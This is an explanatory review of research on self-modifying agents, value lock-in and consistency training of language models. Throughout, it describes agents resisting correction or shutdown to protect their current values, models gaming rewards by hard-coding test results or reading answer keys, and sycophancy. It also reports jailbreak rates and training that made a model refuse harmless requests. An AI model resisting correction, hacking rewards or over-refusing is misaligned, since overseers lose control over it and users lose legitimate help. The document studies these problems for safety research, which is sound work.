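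A system that can rewrite itself also has a reason to guard its utility function, because a small change to that function alters everything the system does afterwards. In Omohundro's example, an agent that loves books might acquire the goal of burning them, through a random change or at the suggestion of an arsonist. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives a milder case, in which a chess robot resists having checkers added to its goals because it would then play less chess. If such a system succeeds, the result is value lock-in, where an agent's values, right or wrong, are protected against later correction.

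Omohundro allows for exceptions in which a system would change its own utility function. It might delete part of the function to save storage space. It might add a taste for revenge and reveal this to its rivals so that they leave it alone. It might also have an odd utility function that refers to itself, such as one that rewards the system for storing a different function. Self-Aware Systems adds that a system facing destruction would rather accept a change that preserves some of its goals.

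The second half of this argument is stronger than the first. The first half relies on money pumps, which an agent with preferential gaps can avoid by planning. The second half requires much less than full coherence. The chess robot has a reason to refuse checkers as long as it prefers more chess to less, even if it has many gaps in its other preferences. A repair therefore matters most when it gives an agent a definite preference about something its overseers may later want to change.

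Some philosophers reject the second half as well. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that abandons a goal at no point fails to pursue a goal it still has. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she stops painting on the second day, but by then she no longer wants a blue wall. A critic replied in an online discussion that Marian's mistake comes on the first day, when she still has the goal and neglects a step it requires. One of the paper's authors agreed that AI systems might keep their goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality.

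*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites an analysis by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow that finds a bias toward preserving desires but not toward survival. Such a bias shows the direction of an incentive but not its strength, so we can't use it to predict how hard an agent would resist.

### Three kinds of self-modifying agent

Much of the disagreement about Marian depends on whether she judges the future by the goal she has now or by the goal she will have then. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) analyses both cases. In its model, an agent repeatedly chooses an ordinary action together with the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. Each step is worth between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ makes later steps count for less, so an agent can get at most 1/(1 − γ) in total.

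Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score of 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent earns an average of 0.5 a step by playing well, for a discounted total of 5. After the switch it would have no reason to play well, and would earn only 0.1 a step by its original function, for a discounted total of 1. Counting from the next step on, three kinds of agent would value the switch as follows.

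| Agent | Keeps its function | Switches |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each moment by the function it will have then | 5 | 10 |
| Is unaware that the switch will change its play | 5 | 5 |
| Foresees the change and judges it by its current function | 5 | 1 |

The first agent, which Everitt and colleagues call hedonistic, optimises its momentary utility. They prove that always choosing the maximum-score function is optimal for it. After that, it might care only about surviving to keep receiving that score, or about nothing at all. The second agent, which they call ignorant, sees no difference between switching and not switching, so it may damage itself by accident. Only the third, which they call realistic, avoids harmful changes. They prove that any changes it makes to its own policy leave its later choices just as good, judged by its original utility function.

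These results assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and knows what each change will do. Its utility function neither rewards nor punishes self-modification in itself. The third agent leaves its utility function unchanged because changing it would have bad consequences, so it needs no special prohibition.

The same calculation can make the agent resist correction by its designers. Suppose they forgot that the chess agent should sometimes let beginners win. A corrected agent would score only 0.3 a step by the original function, or 3 in total, so the realistic agent prefers to keep the mistake and score 5. Everitt and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case directly, because in their model only the agent can change its utility function. But they list resistance to correction as a problem with realistic agents. They also note that an agent meant to change its utility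 function as it learns about human values would want to modify itself to stop learning. They add that safety against self-modification helps little if the original utility function is bad.

### An agent undecided between two sets of values

An agent that hasn't settled on one utility function may have less to protect. Suppose an agent has two plans and is undecided between value function 1, which is correct, and value function 2, which is mistaken.

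| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Function 1 (correct) | 10 | −100 |
| Function 2 (mistaken) | 0 | 12 |

While it is undecided, the agent prefers one option to another only if the first is better by one function and no worse by the other. It therefore has a preferential gap between the plans. Its overseers now offer to correct it so that it acts on function 1 alone. If it accepts, it will choose plan A. If it refuses, it may choose either plan, and the result could be worse by function 1 or better by function 2, so the agent has no strict preference against being corrected.

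An engineer then fills the gap by making the agent use only function 2. The agent now satisfies every axiom and chooses plan B. Function 2 assigns 12 to plan B and 0 to plan A, so the agent would give up as much as 12 units of utility to prevent a correction that would lead it to choose plan A. By the correct function, plan B is 110 units worse than plan A.

The undecided agent is still not safe. It has no preference for correction either, so it may refuse and then choose plan B. If it tosses a coin each time, it refuses half the time and then picks plan B half the time. This gives plan B a probability of 1/4 and an average score, by function 1, of

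0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−100) = −17.5.

The agent might even accept a loss to resist correction. If it gave up 5 to keep plan B available, it would end up with 7 by function 2, compared with 0 if it accepted the correction. A designer could prevent this by adding a rule that the agent resists only when resisting is better by both functions. Taking a loss to resist is always worse by function 1, which gives the corrected agent the full 10, so the agent would never do it. Thornley's shutdown proposal similarly needs a condition against taking a loss to shift the odds, because a gap alone doesn't stop an agent from resisting.

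Settling on function 2 is also only one of the coherent repairs available. The engineer could have the agent treat its indecision as uncertainty, give function 1 a probability p, and maximise the average. Plan A then scores 10p and plan B scores

−100p + 12(1 − p) = 12 − 112p,

so the agent chooses plan A whenever p is above about 10%. This agent obeys the axioms as fully as the one that settled on function 2, but it still takes account of the enormous loss that plan B might cause.

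The method depends on how the engineer compares the two scales. Multiplying every score on function 2 by a hundred wouldn't change how that function ranks the plans or any gambles between them, but the agent would then choose plan A only if p were above about 92%. The axioms don't determine the right scale or whether to discard function 1.

### When imperfect agents rewrite themselves

A good utility function may not stay safe either, because the guarantee for realistic agents assumes that they always choose the best available action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) examined agents that choose slightly worse actions than the best, and agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or the wrong discount factor.

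Only the imperfect choosers can get steadily worse by modifying themselves. If their choices can fall short of the best by up to ε, the most they can lose at step t, out of the value still attainable then, is

ε/γ^(t−1), up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ).

The next table applies their formulas with an error of 0.01 and γ = 0.9, which makes 10 the most an agent can get. The formulas are exact only up to a constant factor.

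| Imperfection | Largest loss, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Slightly worse choices | 0.01 at step 1, 0.10 at step 23, everything by step 67 |
| Slightly wrong utility function | 0.2 at any step |
| Slightly wrong beliefs | 1.65 at any step |

The loss grows because the agent discounts the future. With γ = 0.9, a loss of 10 that is 66 steps away counts as just under 0.01 today. That is within the agent's margin of error, so it may accept a change to itself now that will ruin everything it cares about later. An agent that discounts more heavily can deteriorate even faster. The other imperfect agents don't deteriorate in this way, because they always choose the action they judge best and so refuse any change that looks harmful to them. An agent with the wrong discount factor can also lose value, but its loss doesn't grow over time.

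These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect chooser will do this badly. They also assume that the agent can rewrite itself without limit and that nobody corrects it. Still, the result weakens the idea that an agent with good values will preserve them. Even an agent that starts with the right utility function may need outside correction.

The small loss from a wrong utility function is also of limited reassurance, because it depends on an error of only 0.01 in the value of each step. With an error of 0.5, the agent could lose all 10 under the same formula. The loss neither grows nor shrinks over time because the agent keeps the same utility function.

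### Coherence and value change in language models

These arguments concern idealised agents, but in *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 language models on 500 possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each model which of two events it would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders, and fitted a utility function to the answers. The fitted functions predicted larger models' answers more accurately than smaller models' answers. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their possible outcomes. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

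Some of the values the researchers found were plainly mistaken. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, valued one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The models' coherence did not prevent these judgements, but it made them easier to detect, because the researchers inferred the exchange rates from many separate choices.

Mazeika and colleagues also measured the models' attitudes to having their values changed. For many pairs of events, they added to the list a future in which the model's preference between the two had reversed, and estimated how much the model valued that future. They then calculated the correlation between the strength of the original preference and the value of its reversal. A low correlation means that a model tends to dislike reversals of its strongest preferences most. Larger models had lower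 correlations.

This is the measurement closest to the worry about value lock-in, but it can't show that coherence makes a model resist correction. It compares different models, and the larger ones also differ in their training data, abilities and knowledge of the world. The score may also partly measure coherence itself, because a small model that answers almost at random will have a correlation near zero whatever its attitude to change. A larger model with the same attitude but steadier answers could have a clearly negative correlation.

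The models were also only stating preferences about imagined futures. Mazeika and colleagues say that their results do not show current models actively resisting changes to their values. They also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizen assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in situations the training had not covered. The model had no control over its own training, whatever its attitude to change.

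Later work supports part of the trend. Across the 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested, the correlation between capability and the strength of preferences was 0.51 for questions and 0.55 for professional tasks, and similar trends appeared with six other measures of capability. Developers are unlikely to have wanted some of these preferences. For example, nearly every model preferred questions that called for the kind of writing it produced when left to itself over questions real people had asked. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the models would accept changes to their preferences. They also had no versions of the models from before the later stages of training, so they could not tell where the preferences came from.

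In *Incoherent Values*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) dispute the link between coherence and scale. They took 100 events from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They then had models choose between each version and each of 30 unrelated events, 20 times per pair. If a model chooses a modest improvement to a city's parks over some other event 60% of the time, it should choose a larger improvement over that event at least as often. A model passed on a given event and comparison only if it never chose a more attractive version less often than a less attractive one.

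The average pass rate across 16 model configurations was 59.5%. Results for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did not rise steadily with size.

| Model | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

All three models did better when they could reason before answering, and the smallest model with reasoning outperformed the largest without it. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%.

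This is a much stricter test than looking for cycles, because a single small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. The models' choice rates mostly rose as the events became more attractive, and when the models compared two versions of the same event directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. More capable models may therefore have fewer cycles but still have preferences that fit together poorly when the options change. The comparison within the GPT-5.4 family also covers only three models, and Ajayi and colleagues point out that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

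Even a utility function that predicts a model's choices well may have little influence on what the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utility functions to seven models that correctly predicted 94.4% of choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt promised that if the work won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance.

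The models were able to do better work, since judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged them to try harder. The models also did worse work when winning would fund something harmful. So outcomes can affect a model's effort, but the fitted preferences didn't predict when. A model that says it would dislike a change to its values may likewise do nothing to prevent one. However, the experiment measured only writing quality and didn't give the models a chance to interfere with their own correction.

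To show that coherence causes resistance, researchers would have to make a model more coherent while changing its abilities and the content of its values as little as possible. They could then give the original and altered models the same opportunity to block a correction. None of these studies did this. Their results could mean that coherence causes resistance, or that larger models acquire both coherence and a preference against having their values changed from the same training.

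### When settled values help

An agent that is open to correction may also be open to manipulation. The arsonist in Omohundro's example needs only to suggest that the book-loving agent change its values, and an agent that doesn't object to being changed has no reason to ignore him. Such an agent might also change itself. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which looks for goals that accept updates from an agent's overseers, warns against goals that give the agent a reason to alter them. For example, an agent would have such a reason if it could deter its rivals by giving itself a taste for revenge.

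Current language models have a related problem. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes research showing that the characters models adopt drift over long conversations, and that models comply with harmful requests more readily the further they are from their usual character. In their own experiment, Jhaveri and colleagues repeatedly rejected answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B without giving it any other reason to misbehave. The model expressed more frustration and became more likely to break rules, and the rate at which it read an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. Training the model on its own accounts of solving problems reduced the frustration and the rule-breaking. These results, which the paper calls preliminary, suggest that making a model steadier can make it safer.

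Ajayi and colleagues make a broader case for coherence, arguing that people can trust an agent only if its conduct in one situation helps them predict what it will do in another. An incoherent agent might give acceptable answers throughout testing and then behave quite differently in use. But Ajayi and colleagues also require the agent's values to be reasonable.

The two-value example shows how these considerations trade off. An agent settled on function 1 would pay up to 110 to stop a manipulator from switching it to function 2, and by the correct function that resistance is exactly what people should want. If a repair has a chance q of settling the agent on function 1, and the repaired agent successfully resists all later changes, its average score by function 1 is

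10q − 100(1 − q) = 110q − 100.

The undecided agent that tosses coins scores −17.5 when its overseers offer to correct it, so the repair is better only if q is above 75%. If a manipulator instead offers to settle the agent on function 2, the undecided agent accepts half the time. When it refuses, it picks plan B half the time, so it ends up with plan B three times in four and scores −72.5. The repair is then better as long as q is above 25%.

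These thresholds depend on the invented scores and the coin tosses, but the comparison holds more generally. There is more reason to settle an agent's values when they are more likely to be right, and when whoever next tries to change them is more likely to make them worse. A developer who controls access to a model and still doubts its values has a good reason to wait. That reason is weaker if anyone can download and retrain the model, although a model that doesn't control its own training may be unable to protect its values even if they are good.

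## What happens when language models are trained to be consistent

Consistency training teaches a model to give matching outputs across related prompts, samples or formats, usually without human-written answers. In experiments, researchers measure a model's behaviour before and after this training instead of comparing different models.

### Matching answers and coherent preferences

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models for consistency more widely. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, but some faults, such as telling users what they want to hear (sycophancy), only show when one compares several answers. Pres and colleagues propose that developers pick a set of related prompts and a rule that scores 0 if the model's answers fit together and −1 if they don't, then train the model to raise its average score. For sycophancy, the prompts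 might ask the same question with and without the user's opinion, and the rule would require answers with the same meaning.

The rule could also come from a preference axiom. For example, it could give a score of −1 whenever three choices form a cycle. But most methods only test whether the model gives the same answer to different versions of one question. The file assistant could pass that test and still have cyclic preferences. It could prefer asking to logging, logging to silence, and silence to asking, however the office worded the question. Experiments on consistency training are therefore indirect evidence about the effects of repairing preferences.

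Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) uses pairs of prompts. A clean prompt might ask whether 2 + 2 is 4 or 5, and its wrapped version adds that a maths expert usually picks 5. The model answers the clean prompt, and developers then train it to give the same answer to the wrapped one.

Activation consistency training (ACT) uses the same pairs but matches the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, instead of its words. Irpan, Turner and colleagues introduced it in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) after a test on a small model, Gemma 2 2B. When they copied the activations from the clean prompt into the model as it processed the wrapped one, the model avoided the suggested wrong answer 86% of the time instead of 49%.

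Other methods have the model write its own training examples. In self-confidence training, the model writes three answers to a prompt, and developers train it on the answer it gave the highest average log-probability per token. In self-refinement, the model drafts an answer, revises it, and trains on the revision.

### Seven methods and four induced faults

All these methods treat the model's own behaviour as the standard. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when that behaviour is bad. They took seven open-weight models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters and deliberately gave them one of four faults:

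- Sycophancy: they trained a model on about 20 arithmetic problems in which the user proposed the right answer and the model confirmed it. The model then tended to confirm wrong answers too.
- Reward hacking: the model learned to score well without doing the task, for example by writing code that contained the expected test results.
- Emergent misalignment: after training on risky financial advice, the model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.
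- Spurious correlation: the model learned to rate a restaurant review as positive if it mentioned the ambiance.

Before consistency training, the models were sycophantic in 77.6% of tests on average and hacked rewards in 76.1%. The rates were 18.0% for emergent misalignment and 40.3% for spurious correlation.

Africa and Mani tested three further methods. Diverse decoding generates three answers in different ways and has a separate ranking model pick the best. Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if it agrees with one the model gives when it reasons step by step or replies in a structured format. In self-rewarding, the model grades its own answer and learns to reproduce the answer with the grade attached. As a control, they had some models write a single answer to each prompt and learn from it, with no scoring, revision or comparison.

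The researchers count 602 runs, including 80 for ACT and BCT combined. Their tables list 80 runs for each, which would bring the total to 682. The next table gives the average change in each fault, in percentage points, for models of up to 20 billion parameters.

| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −55.2 | −17.2 | +9.5 | +18.8 |
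| BCT | −48.5 | −17.5 | −13.2 | +10.0 |
| Diverse decoding | −27.7 | +0.2 | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Self-refinement | −11.6 | −5.3 | +0.1 | +7.8 |
| Self-confidence | −2.8 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| Multi-view consistency | −2.0 | −1.4 | +2.5 | +4.2 |
| Self-rewarding | −1.5 | −1.9 | −2.7 | +6.0 |
| Control | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

(In their text, Africa and Mani give smaller reductions in reward hacking for diverse decoding and self-refinement, 21.5 and 9.9 points. Those averages probably include the 70B models, which behaved differently.)

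Reward hacking and emergent misalignment mostly became rarer, and sycophancy mostly became more common. The 10.0-point increase in sycophancy after BCT could be chance, since sycophancy fell in 7 of the 20 runs. Spurious correlation showed no overall effect, becoming rarer in 86 of 173 runs. Its results for ACT and BCT went in opposite directions but were not statistically significant.

The training also increased compliance with harmful requests, although nobody had targeted that behaviour. The average score on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that measures such compliance, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. The starting average was so close to zero that it could hardly have fallen, but a developer who checked only for reward hacking would have missed the increase.

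The large effects of ACT and BCT may partly reflect general damage to the models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores 0.25, the models averaged 0.282 after ACT and 0.257 after BCT, compared with about 0.52 after the five other methods. These figures need some caution because the paper's tables of general ability don't entirely agree with one another. A model that has lost most of its abilities will also have trouble cheating on a coding test. It might also look more sycophantic, because the judge had to classify each reply as either agreeing with the user's wrong answer or correcting it, so a confused reply that failed to correct the answer could count as agreement.

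### Choosing the best of several answers

Africa and Mani prove a result about methods that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. If the probability that an answer is bad never falls as its score rises, generating more answers never lowers the risk that the chosen one is bad. If that probability never rises with the score, generating more answers never raises the risk.

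Suppose half of a model's answers are bad and the bad ones always score higher, perhaps because flattery sounds confident. The best of three answers is good only if all three are good, so the probability that it is bad is

1 − 0.5³ = 0.875.

When each answer independently has a 50% chance of being bad and bad answers always score higher than good ones, the highest-scoring of ten answers is bad over 99.9% of the time. If bad answers always scored lower, the highest-scoring of three would be bad only 12.5% of the time. Even when the score is a less reliable guide, choosing the highest-scoring answer tends to favour the upper part of the range, which does harm if bad answers are more common there.

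A developer can check this before training by measuring how often high-scoring and low-scoring answers are bad. In most of Africa and Mani's cases, the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. In one case, the share of bad answers ranged from 47% to 56% across ten bands of scores. Even if that share rose steadily with score, keeping the highest-scoring of three answers would add only two or three points, far too little to explain the largest changes in the table.

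Selection was also unnecessary. The researchers varied the number of answers from 1 to 16 for a Llama 3.1 8B model that hacked rewards. With one answer there is nothing to select, yet all three methods reduced reward hacking more with one answer than with sixteen. The researchers conclude that the main cause is probably a general shift in how the model responds after training on its own text, but they leave open how this shift works. The source of the text also seems to matter. Replacing half of the training answers with answers from the original 8B model roughly doubled the reduction in reward hacking, while using answers from a stronger 70B model instead almost eliminated the reduction.

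The control results partly support this explanation. Learning from a single answer reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points, more than self-confidence, multi-view consistency or self-rewarding did. It had almost no effect on sycophancy, but four of the five methods that generate training answers increased sycophancy by 4 to 8 points. Africa and Mani infer that self-training suppresses some faults, while the extra steps of scoring, selecting and revising make sycophancy worse.

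The evidence for the effect on sycophancy is fairly weak. When the researchers compared each method with the control on the same models, only multi-view consistency was significantly worse. The largest of the four increases came from self-refinement, which revises a draft rather than selecting among answers, so the theorem can't explain it. Choosing answers with a separate reward model, a common step in training language models, raised sycophancy by only 1.5 points on average, though it reduced it in just 2 of 20 runs.

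Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy responds differently because it is a more uniform habit. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while the reward hacking took many forms. Answers from 8B and 70B models to the same prompts differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Training for consistency may reinforce a habit that is already consistent and break up one that isn't. Similarly, the weeding machine's inconsistency limited the harm from its mistaken goal.

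The results for 70B models fit this pattern less neatly. Reward hacking rose by 23.0 points on average and didn't fall in any of the 10 runs, while emergent misalignment fell in all 10, by an average of 22.2 points. The researchers suggest that larger models may cheat in a more uniform way. This explanation would fit the theory, but they proposed it after seeing the results and had only one run for each combination of model, method and fault.

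### What the model was like beforehand

ACT and BCT look much better in experiments on ordinary models. Irpan and colleagues tested how often Gemma 3 27B resisted a user's wrong suggestion. The rate rose from 67.8% to 79.5% with BCT and to 80.1% with ACT, and the model's MMLU score also rose slightly. BCT also made Gemini 2.5 Flash much harder to jailbreak, or trick into answering a harmful request. The success rate of jailbreaks on one test fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But BCT also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. On one set of these, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%.

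The main difference between these results and Africa and Mani's is probably how the models behaved before training. Suppose a model gives a good answer to 90% of clean prompts but only 60% of wrapped ones. If BCT works perfectly, the second figure rises to 90%. If the model gives a good answer to only 30% of clean prompts, the same training brings it to 30% on wrapped prompts too, even if it used to do better on them.

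Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe. To avoid this in the jailbreak experiments, they used only harmful requests that the model refused when asked directly but answered when the request was disguised, so it always had a good answer to copy. Africa and Mani explain the contrast in the same way. Their models were already sycophantic and could pass that fault on through their own answers.

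This explanation doesn't fully account for the ACT and BCT results, however. In the researchers' example of a clean prompt for these methods, the user asks for a greatest common divisor without suggesting an answer. A sycophantic model has no suggestion to agree with, so its answer should be reasonable to copy. The loss of general ability may explain more of the increase in sycophancy in those runs.

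A comparison of two versions of Llama 3.1 8B shows more directly that the starting point matters. The base version had only learned to predict text, while the instruction-tuned version had also learned to follow instructions and respond to human feedback. Africa and Mani made both versions sycophantic and then applied the five methods that generate training answers. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base version and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version.

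The average rise across the five smaller models was only about 4 points, so the other three must have averaged less than one point. Most of the average increase from these five methods therefore came from a single base model. Across all seven methods, sycophancy fell in only 43 of 174 runs, but this count doesn't show how often it rose rather than stayed the same in the others. Africa and Mani still recommend checking instruction-tuned models, because the protection may vary with how developers trained them. They also note that some developers may apply consistency training to a base model before any training on human feedback.

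Deliberately damaged models are useful because researchers know which fault they put in and can measure it before and after consistency training. But a habit that a model learns from 20 arithmetic problems may be quite different from sycophancy that develops during ordinary training. Africa and Mani also left out runs in which the fault didn't take hold, and they didn't test models that deceive their developers. Their experiments show that consistency training can strengthen a fault, but not how often it does so in models that people use.

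Ordinary models can also get worse. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which Africa co-wrote, compared BCT, ACT and two other activation-level methods on instruction-tuned models. Most results were good. For example, after BCT, attackers gained nothing by writing the opening words of a model's reply to a harmful request.

Gautam and colleagues also used BCT to train Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when a user kept rejecting its answers. Its average frustration score, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell from 4.50 to 0.54, but the success rate of jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%. The researchers think the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is helpful with an impatient user but harmful when the model should refuse. The three activation-level methods increased frustration.

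Training can also transfer helpfully. When Gautam and colleagues trained the same model only on jailbreaks, a measure of its sycophancy fell by more than half. They suggest that training transfers well when two situations call for the same response, such as refusing to follow a misleading prompt, and badly when the situations call for opposite responses.

The training method also affects the side effects. BCT fixes its training answers in advance. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) instead have the model answer the wrapped prompt at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model, which is given only the clean prompt, then rates how likely each part of that answer is, and the model learns to write answers that the copy rates as likely. This reduced the rate of sycophantic answers from 15.4%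 to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% for BCT. It also largely avoided losses of ability, such as a 28-point drop on a maths test in one of the BCT models. But the method still assumes that the model behaves well on one prompt in each pair.

### Losing correct hints along with wrong ones

Even when a model starts out well and resists pressure afterwards, it may have become less useful, because users' suggestions are sometimes right and a sensible model would take that into account.

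Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50%, B 30%, and C and D 10% each. A user then suggests B. If users' suggestions are right 80% of the time, and the wrong ones fall evenly on the other three answers, Bayes' rule raises the probability of B to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2/3) ≈ 0.84.

A model with coherent beliefs should therefore switch to B. BCT would train it to stay with A, the answer it gives when nobody makes a suggestion. In this case, consistency across prompts conflicts with coherent beliefs.

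Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested whether trained models still use correct hints. They applied four methods (BCT, ACT, one that matches the model's attention patterns, and rate matching) to two ordinary instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the same multiple-choice questions.

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) introduces rate matching, which compares only how often a behaviour occurs with and without the hint, not the whole response. Responses to a prompt without the hint never mention it, so a model that learns to copy them may also learn to leave the hint out of its written reasoning. If the model still followed hints, this would be harder to notice. Rate matching avoids most of the pressure to omit the hint.

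All four methods made the models less likely to follow wrong hints, but they also made the models less likely to follow correct ones, by about as much. Gupta and colleagues checked this on questions that the models got wrong without help. The models followed each kind of hint more than half the time before training and far less often afterward. Depending on the method and model, the drop for correct hints was between 2 points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones.

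This follows from what the training rewards, since a model can fully satisfy any of the four methods by ignoring the hint. Also, about 80% of the hints in the training data were wrong. Even when a hint was right, it often disagreed with the model's own answer, which BCT uses as the target.

Gupta and colleagues tried to correct this by giving BCT better targets. One version moved each target toward the suggested answer, as if the suggestion had an 80% chance of being right, much like the calculation above. It preserved more of the influence of correct hints, but only by weakening the training's effect on all hints. On Gemma, correct hints still lost 1.45 times as much influence as wrong ones, compared with 1.26 times for ordinary BCT. Another version used the true answers to decide which targets to keep, but it also failed to teach the models to tell correct hints from wrong ones.

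The resistance to wrong hints also depended on where the hint appeared. In training, every hint came before the question. When the researchers moved it to after the answer options, most of the methods worked much less well. For hints that the untrained Llama model had followed about equally often in both places, ACT removed 82% of their influence when they came before the options but only 17% when they came after.

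Tests inside the models suggest this happens because the training reduced how strongly hints moved the answer but left the mechanism in place. Earlier work had shown that a small group of components carries the influence of hints to the answer. Gupta and colleagues reset these components to the state they would have had without a hint, which corrected between 60% and 91% of the remaining errors that hints caused. Resetting random components in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

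These experiments covered only two fairly small models, which answered with a single letter. Models that reason at length before answering might learn to judge hints better. Pres and colleagues write that it is still unclear when consistency makes a model more robust and when it makes it too rigid. A model might also learn to avoid contradicting itself by giving cautious, empty answers, so they recommend combining consistency training with rewards for being helpful and specific.

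### Testing after training

Developers could easily miss these effects. The original tests of the four methods used only wrong hints and kept the trained hint in the same position as in training, so a model that ignored every hint would have looked like a complete success. Gupta and colleagues recommend also testing the same questions with correct hints and with hints in new positions.

Africa and Mani advise developers to reduce consistent faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, and not to assume that choosing among more answers makes the result safer. They also recommend checking for harmful behaviour again after training, even if the model passed an earlier check. Developers should run this check on a model of the size they plan to release, because a method that reduced reward hacking in an 8B model may increase it in a 70B one.

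## Repairs designed to leave good conduct unchanged

Developers can test an agent after a repair to see what has gone wrong. If they already know which conduct matters, they can instead require the repair to preserve it.

### Setting conditions in advance

Suppose an agent has preferences P that violate an axiom. The developer lists a protected set of situations in which the agent now behaves well, and looks for new preferences Q that

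minimise d(P, Q),

where Q must satisfy the axiom and must lead to the same choices as P in every protected situation. The distance d could be, for example, the number of pairs of options that P and Q rank differently.

The file assistant prefers asking (A) to logging (L), logging to silent deletion (S), and silent deletion to asking. Reversing any one of these three preferences breaks the cycle, and each reversal gives a different ranking.

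The office wants the assistant to keep asking before it deletes anything, rather than delete silently. Protecting the assistant's current choice between asking and silence won't achieve this, because the assistant picks silence. But suppose that when logging is also an option, the office's software makes the assistant compare logging with silence, and then the winner with asking. The assistant picks logging over silence and then asking over logging, so it ends up asking, and the office can protect that result.

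| Protected conduct | Closest rankings that preserve it |
|---|---|
| None | A ≻ L ≻ S, L ≻ S ≻ A and S ≻ A ≻ L |
| Asks when all three options are open | A ≻ L ≻ S |
| Logs when it cannot ask | A ≻ L ≻ S and L ≻ S ≻ A |
| All three of its two-way choices | None |

Protecting the three-way choice leaves a single best repair. The repaired assistant still differs from the original in one case. When the log is out of order, it asks instead of deleting silently. A protected set can also be too large. In the last row of the table, the protected set contains all three two-way choices, which make up the cycle, so no ranking preserves them all.

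### When no repair qualifies

A protected set can also be too large when good conduct depends on a preferential gap. Suppose a designer wants the warehouse program to stay neutral about when staff stop it. The designer protects its random choices between a short night with 50 orders packed and a long night with 99, and between the same short night and a long night with 100. To keep the program useful, the designer also protects its preference for 100 orders over 99. An engineer then asks for the program's preferences to be made complete.

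Thornley's proof shows that no preferences meet all these conditions, because a program with complete preferences can be indifferent between the short night and at most one of the long nights. A different measure of distance wouldn't help, because there would still be no candidates to measure. The engineer has to give up the repair, the program's neutrality, or its usefulness.

This result concerns lives of known length. Thornley expects a deployed agent of this kind to have complete preferences among the options it actually faces, so an engineer who wanted completeness only among those options would have nothing to repair.

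The designer could also protect something weaker than neutrality. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes protecting obedience to shutdown instructions, which a robot with complete preferences can have if obeying earns a large enough bonus. Thorstad would require agents to comply with shutdown requests, and not prevent them, only in specified circumstances, because the best response may vary with the situation. He also drops the requirement that an agent never cause a shutdown request, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might rightly encourage people to shut it down.

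These weaker conditions make a repair possible, but they also protect less. An obedient robot may still prefer some instructions to others and try to influence which one it receives. An agent that complies only in dangerous circumstances must be able to recognise those circumstances.

### Ranking what to give up last

When a repair has to overturn something, the developer needs a way to decide what. Philosophers and computer scientists have mostly studied this problem for beliefs. Their standard theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985.

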